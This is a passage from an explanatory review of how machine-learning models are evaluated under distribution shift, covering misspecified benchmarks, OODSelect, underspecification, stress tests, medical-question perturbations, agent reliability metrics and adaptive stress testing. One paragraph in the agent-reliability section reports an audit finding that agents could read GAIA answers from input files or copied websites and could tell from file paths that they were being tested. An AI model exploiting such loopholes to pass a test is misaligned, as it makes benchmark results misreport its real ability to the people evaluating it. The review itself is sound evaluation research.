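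Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024) had earlier described the change needed in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. Correlations between the answer and features that do not cause it must either reverse in the new domain or become weak enough compared with the noise. In the waterbird example, the classifier that looks only at the background is right 95% of the time on the training distribution. Suppose another classifier recognises birds by their bodies and is right 90% of the time everywhere. If backgrounds in the new domain still match the birds 93% of the time, the background classifier would score higher there too, and the test would reward the shortcut it was supposed to expose. The ranking reverses only when the match falls below 90%.

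Testing at a new hospital may likewise fail to reveal a shortcut. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from the institute that partly funded the research, describes a dataset of chest images in which patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube after diagnosis, so a model that relies on tubes can miss patients who have not yet been treated. If the second hospital's images also come mostly from treated patients, the model will do well there too. Detecting the problem would require images taken before treatment.

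Salaudeen and colleagues call a benchmark well specified if its distribution shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and misspecified otherwise. They derive conditions for a benchmark to be well specified and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they examined still showed the line. They suggest drawing better tests from natural interventions, which are events, such as a pandemic, that change some correlations but leave the task the same. Misspecification may also explain why specialised training methods did no better than standard training in DomainBed, since a method that removes a shortcut has little to gain on a test where the shortcut still works.

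Stanford HAI reports their advice to prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This is sensible for testing reliance on shortcuts, but the absence of a line does not prove that a benchmark is well specified, since random noise weakened the line on CIFAR-10 without any reversed shortcut. A benchmark with a line may still predict accuracy well if the correlations in deployment will resemble those in the test domain.

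### OODSelect

Even when in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy are linearly related across a whole test set, the relationship may not hold for some of its examples. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents OODSelect, a method for finding groups of OOD examples on which models with better ID accuracy do worse.

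They first trained between 710 and 4,200 models on each dataset's ID data, then recorded each model's ID accuracy and which OOD examples it answered correctly. For a fixed subset size S, they searched for the S OOD examples that made the correlation between ID accuracy and accuracy on the subset as low as possible.

Trying every subset would take far too long. Instead, the researchers gave each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and used gradient descent to minimise

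corr(ID accuracy, weighted OOD accuracy) + λ · (S − Σ s_j)²,

with both accuracies on the probit scale. The second term keeps the total weight close to S, and in practice most weights end up near 0 or 1. The researchers repeated the search for many values of S. The table gives the largest subset they tried for each dataset that still had a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| OOD data | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Correlation, all examples | Correlation, subset |
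|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 |
| Online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 |
| Tumour slides, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 |
| Photos from a new collection | 2,656 | 800 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 |
| Tumour slides, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 |
| Photos from a new camera trap | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 |
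| Sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 |

A correlation can be positive overall but negative in most of the data. For example, a model that loses 2 points of accuracy on 77% of patients but gains 20 points on the other 23% improves by about 3 points overall. These numbers are only an illustration, because a correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not by how much.

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was −0.99 for a subset of 30,000 images, −0.46 for 55,000 and about zero for 60,000. Images on which better models are much more likely to fail can keep the overall correlation negative while the search adds others on which better models do no worse. The 77% therefore doesn't mean that better models fail more often on each of those 55,000 images.

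Miller and colleagues found no precise line for the tumour slides, but Salaudeen and colleagues found correlations of 0.80 and 0.99. The choice of models may explain the difference. If a collection includes many poor models and many good ones, its overall correlation can be high even if the models with 95% ID accuracy vary widely in accuracy at the new hospital. When Salaudeen and colleagues used only the rank order of the models, the correlation at the fifth hospital fell from 0.80 to 0.48. Whether a benchmark shows accuracy on the line therefore depends partly on which models researchers include.

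### Does the selection create the reversal?

OODSelect searches for reversals, so finding them is unsurprising. Even if each answer were an independent coin toss weighted by the model's general accuracy, weaker models would do better than stronger ones on some examples by luck, and the search would select those examples.

To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues randomly assigned 60% of the models to the search, 20% to choosing its settings and 20% to the final test. The correlations in the table come from the final 20%. If the reversals were luck, the stronger models would have the advantage again when new models were tested, but the reversals persisted. Selecting examples with some families of networks and testing with others changed the strength of the correlations but not the conclusion. Reasonably large random subsets of the X-rays, by contrast, had correlations close to that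 of the full set.

The reversals therefore reflect something stable about the examples, but not necessarily a spurious correlation. Wrong labels in the test data could produce the same result. In a two-class task, a model that guesses at random will match a wrong label half the time, while an accurate model will rarely match it. Better models would then score lower on these examples, and new models would repeat the pattern.

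To test whether OODSelect simply collects difficult or mislabelled examples, Salaudeen and colleagues examine the examples that models most often get wrong. Correlations on these were usually near zero, which they take as evidence that it does not. But this check is weak. If nearly every model fails on an example, accuracy hardly varies between models, so there is little to correlate. The check would also miss mislabelled examples whose wrong labels weak models often match by chance, since these would not be among the most misclassified.

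Another experiment provides some evidence against wrong labels as the main cause. The researchers tested vision-language models, which are trained on images paired with text, without fine-tuning them on any of these datasets. The models' ID and OOD accuracies were positively correlated on the selected subsets, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. If the models were accurate enough for the comparison to be informative, wrong labels should have penalised the more accurate ones here too. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't prove robustness, since both sets of images may have been new to the models, or both may have been in their training data.

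The researchers tested the held-out models on the same examples they had used in the search. The test therefore shows that the reversal extends to new models, but not that anyone could tell which new patients belong to the affected group. A stricter test would use half of the images to develop a description of the group, then check for the reversal among images in the other half that fit it. The available descriptions are still vague. In the X-ray subset, 68% of images had a label for miscellaneous conditions of the lining around the lungs, compared with 61% of the full set. For everyday photos, the researchers used language models to propose descriptions such as "frost" and "motion blur", but found the results inconsistent.

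In their preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues said accuracy on the line is often an artefact of combining different kinds of examples. In the published abstract they say only that it can be, and the evidence supports this more cautious wording. They recommend using the large subsets as additional test sets, and have released them for that purpose. A hospital that wanted to find such subsets in its own data would need labelled images and a large collection of models. The researchers needed 610 models on the tumour slides and 1,010 on one set of photos before the correlation settled.

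## Stress tests that change inputs and operating conditions

Two models can have the same design, training data and held-out score and still behave differently when conditions change. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines, for example, the network's initial weights. The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a bigger image collection. They tested all the copies on ordinary ImageNet photos, heavily corrupted versions of those photos, and ObjectNet, a set of new photos of familiar objects in varied settings and positions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

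| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary photos | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The 50 copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photos, but their accuracy varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated ones. If the scores on pixelated photos followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would be about 11 percentage points apart. Accuracy on ordinary photos did not help identify the best copy, because its correlation with accuracy on corrupted photos was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A copy that did well on one type of corruption also did not reliably do well on another.

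These results are compatible with accuracy on the line. Miller and colleagues fitted their lines to models with widely different held-out accuracy, and such a line can't rank models with the same held-out accuracy.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues call a training pipeline underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. They illustrate the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. In a population of N people, S are susceptible and I are infected, the disease spreads at rate β, and people stay infectious for D days on average:

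dS/dt = −β·S·I/N

dI/dt = β·S·I/N − I/D

Early in the epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early case numbers therefore determine this difference but not β and D separately. If the growth rate is 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 and D = 10 fit the data, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. But the model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair, and 4.5% with the second. More data from the same early period would not show which pair is correct.

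Underspecification differs from failures caused by a strong spurious correlation. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. Because the ink reflected the doctor's judgement, any model trained for the highest accuracy would use it, whatever its seed. In an underspecified pipeline, some of the possible models may have learned the right features, but the held-out test can't distinguish them from the others.

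A stress test result therefore applies to one trained model, and developers need to repeat the test after retraining, even if nothing else has changed. Because copies vary, developers can also train several and keep the one that does best under stress, with little loss of ordinary accuracy. They would then need new stress data to test the chosen copy fairly, because stress data used to choose a model, like a domain used that way, is no longer new.

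### Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds of stress test. In a stratified test, the developer divides the ordinary test set by some attribute and compares the groups' scores. The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of a skin-condition classifier and compared their accuracy by skin type. For some skin types, accuracy varied more from copy to copy than overall accuracy did, so a developer could have judged one copy fairer than another even though both came from the same pipeline. Small groups give noisier scores, however, and the variation looked larger than chance would explain for only one skin type, which had 798 images (p = 0.03). The researchers call this analysis exploratory.

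A shifted test uses data from a distribution that differs from the training data in a specific way. Cross-domain tests and tests with artificially corrupted data are both examples. Researchers tested ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease on photos from a type of camera absent from training. Performance varied more between copies on these 287 photos than on the 3,712 in the standard test, even after allowing for the smaller sample. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly differed on the new one.

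In a contrastive test, the developer makes matched versions of a single input and compares the model's outputs. D'Amour and colleagues tested models that score how similar two sentences are. They paired "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking". If a model gives the pair with the man a higher score, it has associated the profession with men. The researchers measured the difference between the two scores for many professions and correlated it with the share of women in each profession in the United States. Across 100 models from one pipeline, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although all the models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test.

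Contrastive tests can reveal changes in a model's behavior that don't show up in its average accuracy. If rewording makes a model wrong on 5% of questions that it used to get right, and right on 5% that it used to get wrong, its accuracy stays the same even though its results have changed on 10% of the questions.

### Scoring corrupted images and altered sentences

The corrupted photos in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment come from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photos: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption has five levels of severity, and D'Amour and colleagues' results are for the highest.

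Some corruptions are much harder than others, so a plain average of the error rates would depend heavily on the hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich instead compare each model with AlexNet, an image network from 2012. If E_{s,c}(f) is the error rate of model f on corruption c at severity s, then

CE_c(f) = Σ_s E_{s,c}(f) / Σ_s E_{s,c}(AlexNet),

and the mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions:

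mCE(f) = (1/15) · Σ_c CE_c(f).

A score of 100% means that the model does as badly as AlexNet, and lower is better. A relative version of the score first subtracts each network's error on clean photos, to discount general accuracy as effective robustness does. The two versions can rank models differently. Suppose AlexNet's error rate is 44% on clean photos and 80% in fog. An older model has error rates of 30% and 60%, and a newer one has 20% and 55%. The newer model has the lower corruption error in fog (69% against 75%). But its error rate rises by 35 points, compared with 30 for the older model, so its relative corruption error is higher (97% against 83%).

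For text, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a method called CheckList in 2020, with three types of test. They can be illustrated with a model that classifies airline reviews as positive or negative:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases that isolate one ability. "The food was not good" tests whether the model handles negation, and the right answer is negative.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing "my flight to Chicago" with "my flight to Dallas".
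- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction. Adding "The crew was rude" to a review should not make the model rate it as more positive.

The score is the percentage of cases the model fails. Invariance and directional tests don't require labels, so a developer can run them on unlabelled text from users. But a model that gives every review the same answer would pass every invariance test, so these tests cannot replace measuring accuracy.

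### Do artificial changes predict real ones?

Developers who blur and brighten test images usually want to know how the system will perform with a new camera or a new group of patients. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) compared these classical perturbations with images from a generative model that estimated how a patient's X-ray would have looked on another scanner.

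Their generator has two main parts. An encoder converts an image x into hidden variables z, and a decoder reconstructs the image from z together with stated attributes, such as the type of scanner. To produce a counterfactual image, the researchers encode the original, replace the scanner attribute a with another value a′ and decode the same z:

x → z, then (z, a′) → x′.

The decoder receives the scanner type separately, so z should mainly describe the patient's anatomy, which then stays largely the same in the new image. The method depends on an assumed causal graph, in this case one where scanner type and recorded sex both affect the chest X-ray but neither causes the other.

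Stammel and colleagues trained pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays from only one scanner manufacturer or only one recorded sex, then tested them on the other group. They sampled the real images from the new group to match the original group in age and rate of pneumonia. They measured each classifier's change in average precision, a score that is higher when the classifier ranks pneumonia cases above the rest, and checked how well the change on counterfactual images predicted the change on real ones. In a fourth experiment, classifiers trained on mammograms from one scanner estimated breast density on images from three others.

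In the table below, Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that the test ordered correctly minus the share it ordered incorrectly. The classical column gives the best result among changes to gamma (midtone brightness), contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur.

| Shift | Right direction, counterfactual | Correlation: counterfactual / classical | Kendall's τ: counterfactual / classical |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
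| X-ray scanner | 100% | 0.93 / 0.30 | 0.49 / 0.13 |
| Recorded sex | 83% | 0.85 / about 0.47 | 0.70 / at most 0.36 |
| X-ray scanner and recorded sex | 100% | 0.95 / 0.44 | 0.83 / 0.43 |
| Mammography scanner | 96% | 0.69 / lower | 0.53 / lower |

Counterfactual images also gave better estimates of the size of most changes. On images from Philips scanners, their estimate was off by 1.7 points of average precision, against 4.1 for the best classical perturbation. On images from the other manufacturer, the errors were nearly equal, at 3.2 and 3.1 points. The generator offered little advantage for one of the mammography scanners, where the counterfactual estimate was off by 3.1 points on a related score and the best classical one by 3.3.

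The correlation of 0.93 for X-ray scanners is less impressive than it looks. Nine of the classifiers got worse on average on their new scanner, and the other nine got better on average. If every classifier followed its group, telling the harmful change from the helpful one would be enough to order 81 of the 153 pairs correctly. A τ of 0.49 corresponds to 114 correct pairs, so 33 of the 72 pairs of classifiers facing the same shift would be ordered correctly, which is no better than guessing. The test could predict which change of scanner would do harm, but apparently not which classifier would handle it best. The higher τ for recorded sex suggests that the method can sometimes do both.

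The comparison also favours the generator because Stammel and colleagues trained it on images from the target scanners and from both recorded sexes, though without using diagnoses or images from test patients. The classical perturbations had one fixed strength for every shift. A developer with the same unlabelled images could have adjusted brightness and contrast to match the new scanner, and might have got closer estimates. The method reduces the need for labelled images from a new scanner, but it still needs some images from that scanner to predict performance on it.

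A change in recorded sex is harder to interpret than a change of scanner. Stammel and colleagues point out that the generator may alter anything in the images that correlates with recorded sex, including how staff took the X-ray, so the result does not isolate a biological effect.

### Medical questions without the picture

Large language models are trained on so much data that developers often can't tell which inputs are new to a model. They can still alter a question and check whether the answer changes as it should. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using multiple-choice medical questions with images.

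The first test removed the images. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on a set from the medical journal *JAMA*. A high score without the images shows that the benchmark is a poor measure of the ability to read medical images, though not necessarily that the model is cheating, because the written case may contain enough information for a diagnosis.

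Gu and colleagues therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed could not be answered without the image. Each had five options, so random guessing would score 20%. They also shuffled the options, and replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. GPT-5 scored as follows:

| Version of the question | With image | Without image |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 66.3% | 37.7% |
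| Options in a new order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| All four wrong options replaced | 90.9% | 20.0% |

Without the image, GPT-5 still did much better than chance on the original questions. When the wrong options were replaced, its accuracy fell to chance, even though the right answer was still listed. If it had memorised only the answer to each question, it should have recognised that answer among any alternatives. It was more likely using the combination of options. For example, exam writers often make wrong options resemble the right one, so the option most similar to the others is a good guess. The model could also have memorised entire questions, including the options.

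The effect of shuffling is less certain. Without images, GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right after shuffling, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that it relied on the order. With images, it got eight more right, which they think may be chance. Chance could also explain much of the ten-question drop, although accuracy without images fell for every model they tested this way.

Replacing one wrong option with "Unknown" raised the models' accuracy by 5 to 8 points. The models seem to have ruled out "Unknown" rather than used it to admit that they lacked the information. Ruling out one of five options would by itself raise a random guesser's score from 20% to 25%. GPT-4o, by contrast, often refused to answer when the image was missing, and so scored only 3.4%. Refusing would be the right response in a clinic, but the benchmark counts it as an error.

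In another test, Gu and colleagues changed the correct answer to 40 questions by replacing each image with one that matched an originally wrong option, leaving the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and most other models showed similar drops. The researchers conclude that the models depend on learned pairings of images and answers, but they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. Either explanation could account for the fall in accuracy. The share of errors in which the model chose the old answer would be more informative, since a model that ignores the new image should usually choose that answer.

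### Running an agent more than once

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. Its results can vary even when it repeats the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency across such repeats as one of four dimensions of reliability. The others are robustness to altered conditions, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success) and safety (how often it breaks rules and how much harm results).

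The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first was GAIA, 165 questions that require web searches, calculations and work with files. The second was τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers and changes their bookings in a database. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because the other 24 had errors, such as wrong answer keys. Each agent attempted every task five times.

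They measured outcome consistency by the formula

C_out = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²,

where p is the fraction of an agent's runs on a task that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if one run differs from the rest, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. The formula treats success and failure alike, so it measures something different from accuracy. On GAIA, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page, the least accurate agent succeeded 12.9% of the time and the most accurate 79.2%, but both had an outcome consistency of 0.84. The weaker one was consistent mainly because it kept failing at the same tasks.

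An earlier version of the formula gave every task with mixed results a score of zero. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' public dashboard, explains the mistake, which outside readers spotted in the preprint. The new formula is an improvement, but with few runs it makes agents look more consistent than they are. If an agent's true chance of success on a task is q and it has K independent runs, the expected score is

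(2q − 1)² + 4q(1 − q)/K.

An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but scores computed from five runs would average 0.2. With an 80% chance on every task, the average would be 0.49 instead of the correct 0.36.

Benchmarks often report pass@k, which measures whether an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts. An agent with an independent 80% chance of success per run would almost certainly succeed at least once in five runs, but would have only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. Rabanser and colleagues found a substantial gap between these two success rates for every agent they tested.

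They also measured how much each agent's work varied between runs, comparing how often it used each type of action, the order of its actions, and its use of resources such as time and tool calls. Agents usually chose similar types of action from run to run but varied their order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so, possibly because they can solve a task in more ways. Such variation can be useful for creative work, but it makes auditing harder.

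### Rewording, faults and changed interfaces

To measure robustness, Rabanser and colleagues divided an agent's accuracy under altered conditions by its normal accuracy:

R = min(accuracy under altered conditions / normal accuracy, 1).

The researchers tested three kinds of robustness. For prompt robustness, they had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways, imitating the typos, abbreviations and fragments of real users. For environment robustness, they changed the format of data and tools, so that a flight at "14:00:00" might appear as "2:00 PM" and a field called "flight_number" as "flightNumber". For fault robustness, they simulated timeouts, server errors and other failures in the agent's tools.

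The table summarises the results for all 15 agents on GAIA, with GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, as an example.

| Measure on GAIA | Lowest | Median | Highest | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 46.7% | 79.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Similar types of action | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Similar order of actions | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
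| Similar use of resources | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Fault robustness | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Environment robustness | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Prompt robustness | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

An agent with the median prompt robustness of 0.82 that normally succeeds on half its tasks would succeed on 41% after its prompts were reworded. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy to rewording on τ-bench, but several lost much more on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench allows few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading has a limited effect, whereas on GAIA it can lead an agent to run an entirely different web search.

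Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical faults well but struggle with changes in wording. The fault test may have been too easy. The researchers triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in their published pseudocode the testing software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent. An agent that makes 20 calls per task would see no error in about 65% of its tasks. The researchers also note that their changes to the environment cover only part of what agents meet in practice.

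Rewording a task may also change how hard it is. In one of the researchers' examples, the task is to find the population of the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower. In one reworded version, the user names both France and Paris, which removes two steps of the reasoning. Such errors can make an agent look more robust than it is, while a paraphrase that loses a detail can make it look less robust.

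The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, with safety reported separately. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that it rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy climbed steadily. This contrast is partly due to the scales. On GAIA, the agent with 12.9% accuracy already had a reliability score of 0.69, because it failed consistently and most of the alterations barely affected its performance, so the score had less room to rise. Princeton's comparison of model generations is stronger evidence. It found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 more accurate than their predecessors, but no more reliable on GAIA. Consistency also varies with the type of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists it as 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench.

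These results rely on one setup per benchmark for connecting models to their tools, and faults in that setup can distort them. Princeton researchers audited the software for GAIA and found that agents could read some answers in an input file or look them up on websites that had copied the benchmark. File paths also included the benchmark's name, so an agent could tell that it was being tested. The researchers closed these loopholes before the final measurements. They also added a missing software component, without which agents had failed every task involving a certain type of spreadsheet. An agent that failed such a task all five times received a perfect consistency score for it.

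## Finding failures in extreme scenarios

Blurring a photo or rewording a prompt tests a change the developer thought of in advance. Many serious failures occur only after several unlikely events in sequence, which random testing seldom produces. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) cites simulations of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid other aircraft. Aircraft came dangerously close in roughly 1 in 5,700 of about six million simulated encounters.

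If each random test has a probability p of failure, the chance of at least one failure in n tests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance requires about 3/p tests, or some 17,000 encounters for ACAS X. A computer can run that many, but engineers would have only about three failures to study. Random testing is impractical for much rarer failures. If a failure requires a 1-in-10 disturbance at each of ten consecutive steps, its probability is one in ten billion, and a tester would need about 30 billion runs for a 95% chance of finding it.

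Developers can instead use a simulator to search for failures, keep extreme events out of the training data and test on them, or generate scenes that nobody has recorded.

### Searching for the likeliest failure

Almost any system fails if its surroundings are hostile enough. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane too late for any driver to avoid it. Lee and colleagues therefore look for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure.

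Their method, adaptive stress testing, needs a simulator that contains the system and its surroundings. At each time step t the simulator is in a state s_t, and a disturbance x_t, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's sudden turn, helps to determine the next state. A probability model p(x_t | s_t) specifies how likely each disturbance is. If E is the set of failure states, the aim is to

maximise p(x_0 | s_0) · p(x_1 | s_1) · … · p(x_{T−1} | s_{T−1}), subject to s_T being in E.

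A reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward, picks the disturbances. At every step before the end, it receives log p(x_t | s_t). At the end, it receives a fixed reward of zero or more if the system failed, and −d if it didn't, where d measures how far the system was from failing, for example the smallest distance between two aircraft. The logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product above, so among failing runs, the most likely one earns the highest total reward. The penalty −d guides the learner towards failure before it has found any failures. The penalty must be large, or a likely near miss will earn more than an unlikely collision.

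Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The disturbances were the pedestrian's acceleration and errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. A simplified version shows how the method compares two failures. Suppose the pedestrian's acceleration towards the car follows a bell curve around zero at each of four steps. If z is the acceleration in standard deviations, each step contributes −z²/2 to the log-likelihood, plus a constant that is the same for every path. Suppose also that both of these paths end in a collision:

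| Path | z at each step | Summed log-likelihood | Koren and colleagues' reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sudden lunge | 0, 0, 4, 0 | −8.0 | −1.6 |
| Steady drift | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | −4.5 | −3.7 |

The drift is about 33 (e^3.5) times as likely as the lunge, so adaptive stress testing should return the drift. But Koren and colleagues replaced the log-likelihood with −log(1 + M), where M is the size of the disturbance relative to its normal variation. In this example M equals z, and the last column shows that the lunge would get the higher reward. Their substitute penalises one large disturbance less than several moderate ones, so the collisions they found are not necessarily the most likely under their model of pedestrians.

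Koren and colleagues tried three starting arrangements. In two, the pedestrian turned into the car's path, and the researchers blamed the pedestrian, so the collisions gave the car's designers nothing to fix. In the third, the pedestrian walked from the kerb into the road almost without deviating, and the car hit them because its driving software ignored anyone who was not yet in the road. The designers could fix this by making the software account for people on the pavement too. To find more failures of this kind, a tester could count only collisions that are the car's fault, but that requires a formal definition of fault.

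### Near-collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X while the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their course about 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. The researchers defined failure as two aircraft coming within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

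The administration supplied ACAS X as a finished program whose internal state the researchers could not read. They worked around this by controlling the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same flight, so the learner could return to any earlier moment by replaying the seeds that led to it. It then tried new continuations, mostly from moments that had led to high rewards.

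The researchers searched for near-collisions between aircraft and found them from 18 of 100 starting positions with two aircraft and from 25 of 100 with three. Random sampling of two-aircraft encounters, using the same computing time as the search, found none.

Several near-collisions depended on the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the delay, so the pilot who had been told to climb began climbing from below the other aircraft. Others happened only when pilots did the opposite of the instruction before obeying it, which real pilots rarely do. In simulations with three aircraft, the search exposed a flaw in how the systems coordinate. The systems exchange messages in pairs to decide which aircraft climbs and which descends, and in rare cases all three aircraft received conflicting messages and then the same instruction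 to climb. The developers knew of this flaw and were working on it.

The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the learner when one failed and the other did not. They searched from 2,700 starting positions. Only ACAS X failed on 28 of the flight paths they found, which began at 10 of those positions. When they searched for the opposite result, they found 39 paths, beginning at 22 positions, on which only TCAS failed. Such a comparison is useful when a developer replaces old software, because a new version can be safer overall and still fail where the old one did not. The researchers judged that all the cases in which only ACAS X failed would be rare in operation. Some occurred because ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS, which also spares pilots many unnecessary alerts.

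Engineers have since used the method elsewhere, for example in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020). But a search that finds no failure does not prove that none exists. For the other 82 two-aircraft positions, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether a near-collision was impossible or the search had missed one. Formal verification can prove that no failure exists, but usually only for a simplified model of the system.

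### Withholding the strongest storms

Developers can test weather models on real extremes by removing similar events from the training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, did this with FourCastNet, a neural network from Nvidia that predicts global weather in six-hour steps. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that it is absent from the record.

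FourCastNet learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The researchers prepared five versions of the data for 1979–2015:

- The full set.
- A set without any moment when air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. Lower pressure means a stronger storm.
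- A set of the same size as the second, from which they removed random moments but no strong cyclones.
- Two sets without strong cyclones in only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each set and tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023. For each storm, every network made 51 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions.

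The forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023 are typical. Almost all forecasts from networks trained on the full or randomly reduced set predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 hectopascals, the researchers' threshold for Category 5 in ERA5. Every forecast from networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that the storm would first weaken and that its pressure would stay above 980 hectopascals for all five days. These networks predicted weakening even when forecasts started after a storm had already become strong. The smaller amount of training data is ruled out as the cause, because networks trained on the randomly reduced set still predicted the low pressure.

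Ordinary scores did not reveal the problem, because the networks trained without strong cyclones were about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of the strongest ones. A forecaster relying on those scores would have discovered the weakness only when a Category 5 storm arrived.

Networks trained without strong cyclones from one basin did much better there than networks trained without strong cyclones from any basin. In the Western Pacific, they matched networks trained on the full dataset on 3 of 13 storms. All the training sets contained many examples of very low pressure outside the tropics, but these did not help in the same way. Wind speed rises steeply as pressure falls in tropical cyclones, but the relationship is much weaker in storms at higher latitudes. The networks benefited from training on storms that work the same way, rather than on low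 pressure alone. In a later article, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues mention similar findings for extreme rainfall in other AI weather models.

The experiment covers one type of extreme and one model, which the researchers chose partly because newer ones cost much more to train. They expect similar models to have the same limitation, but did not test any.

### Record-breaking weather

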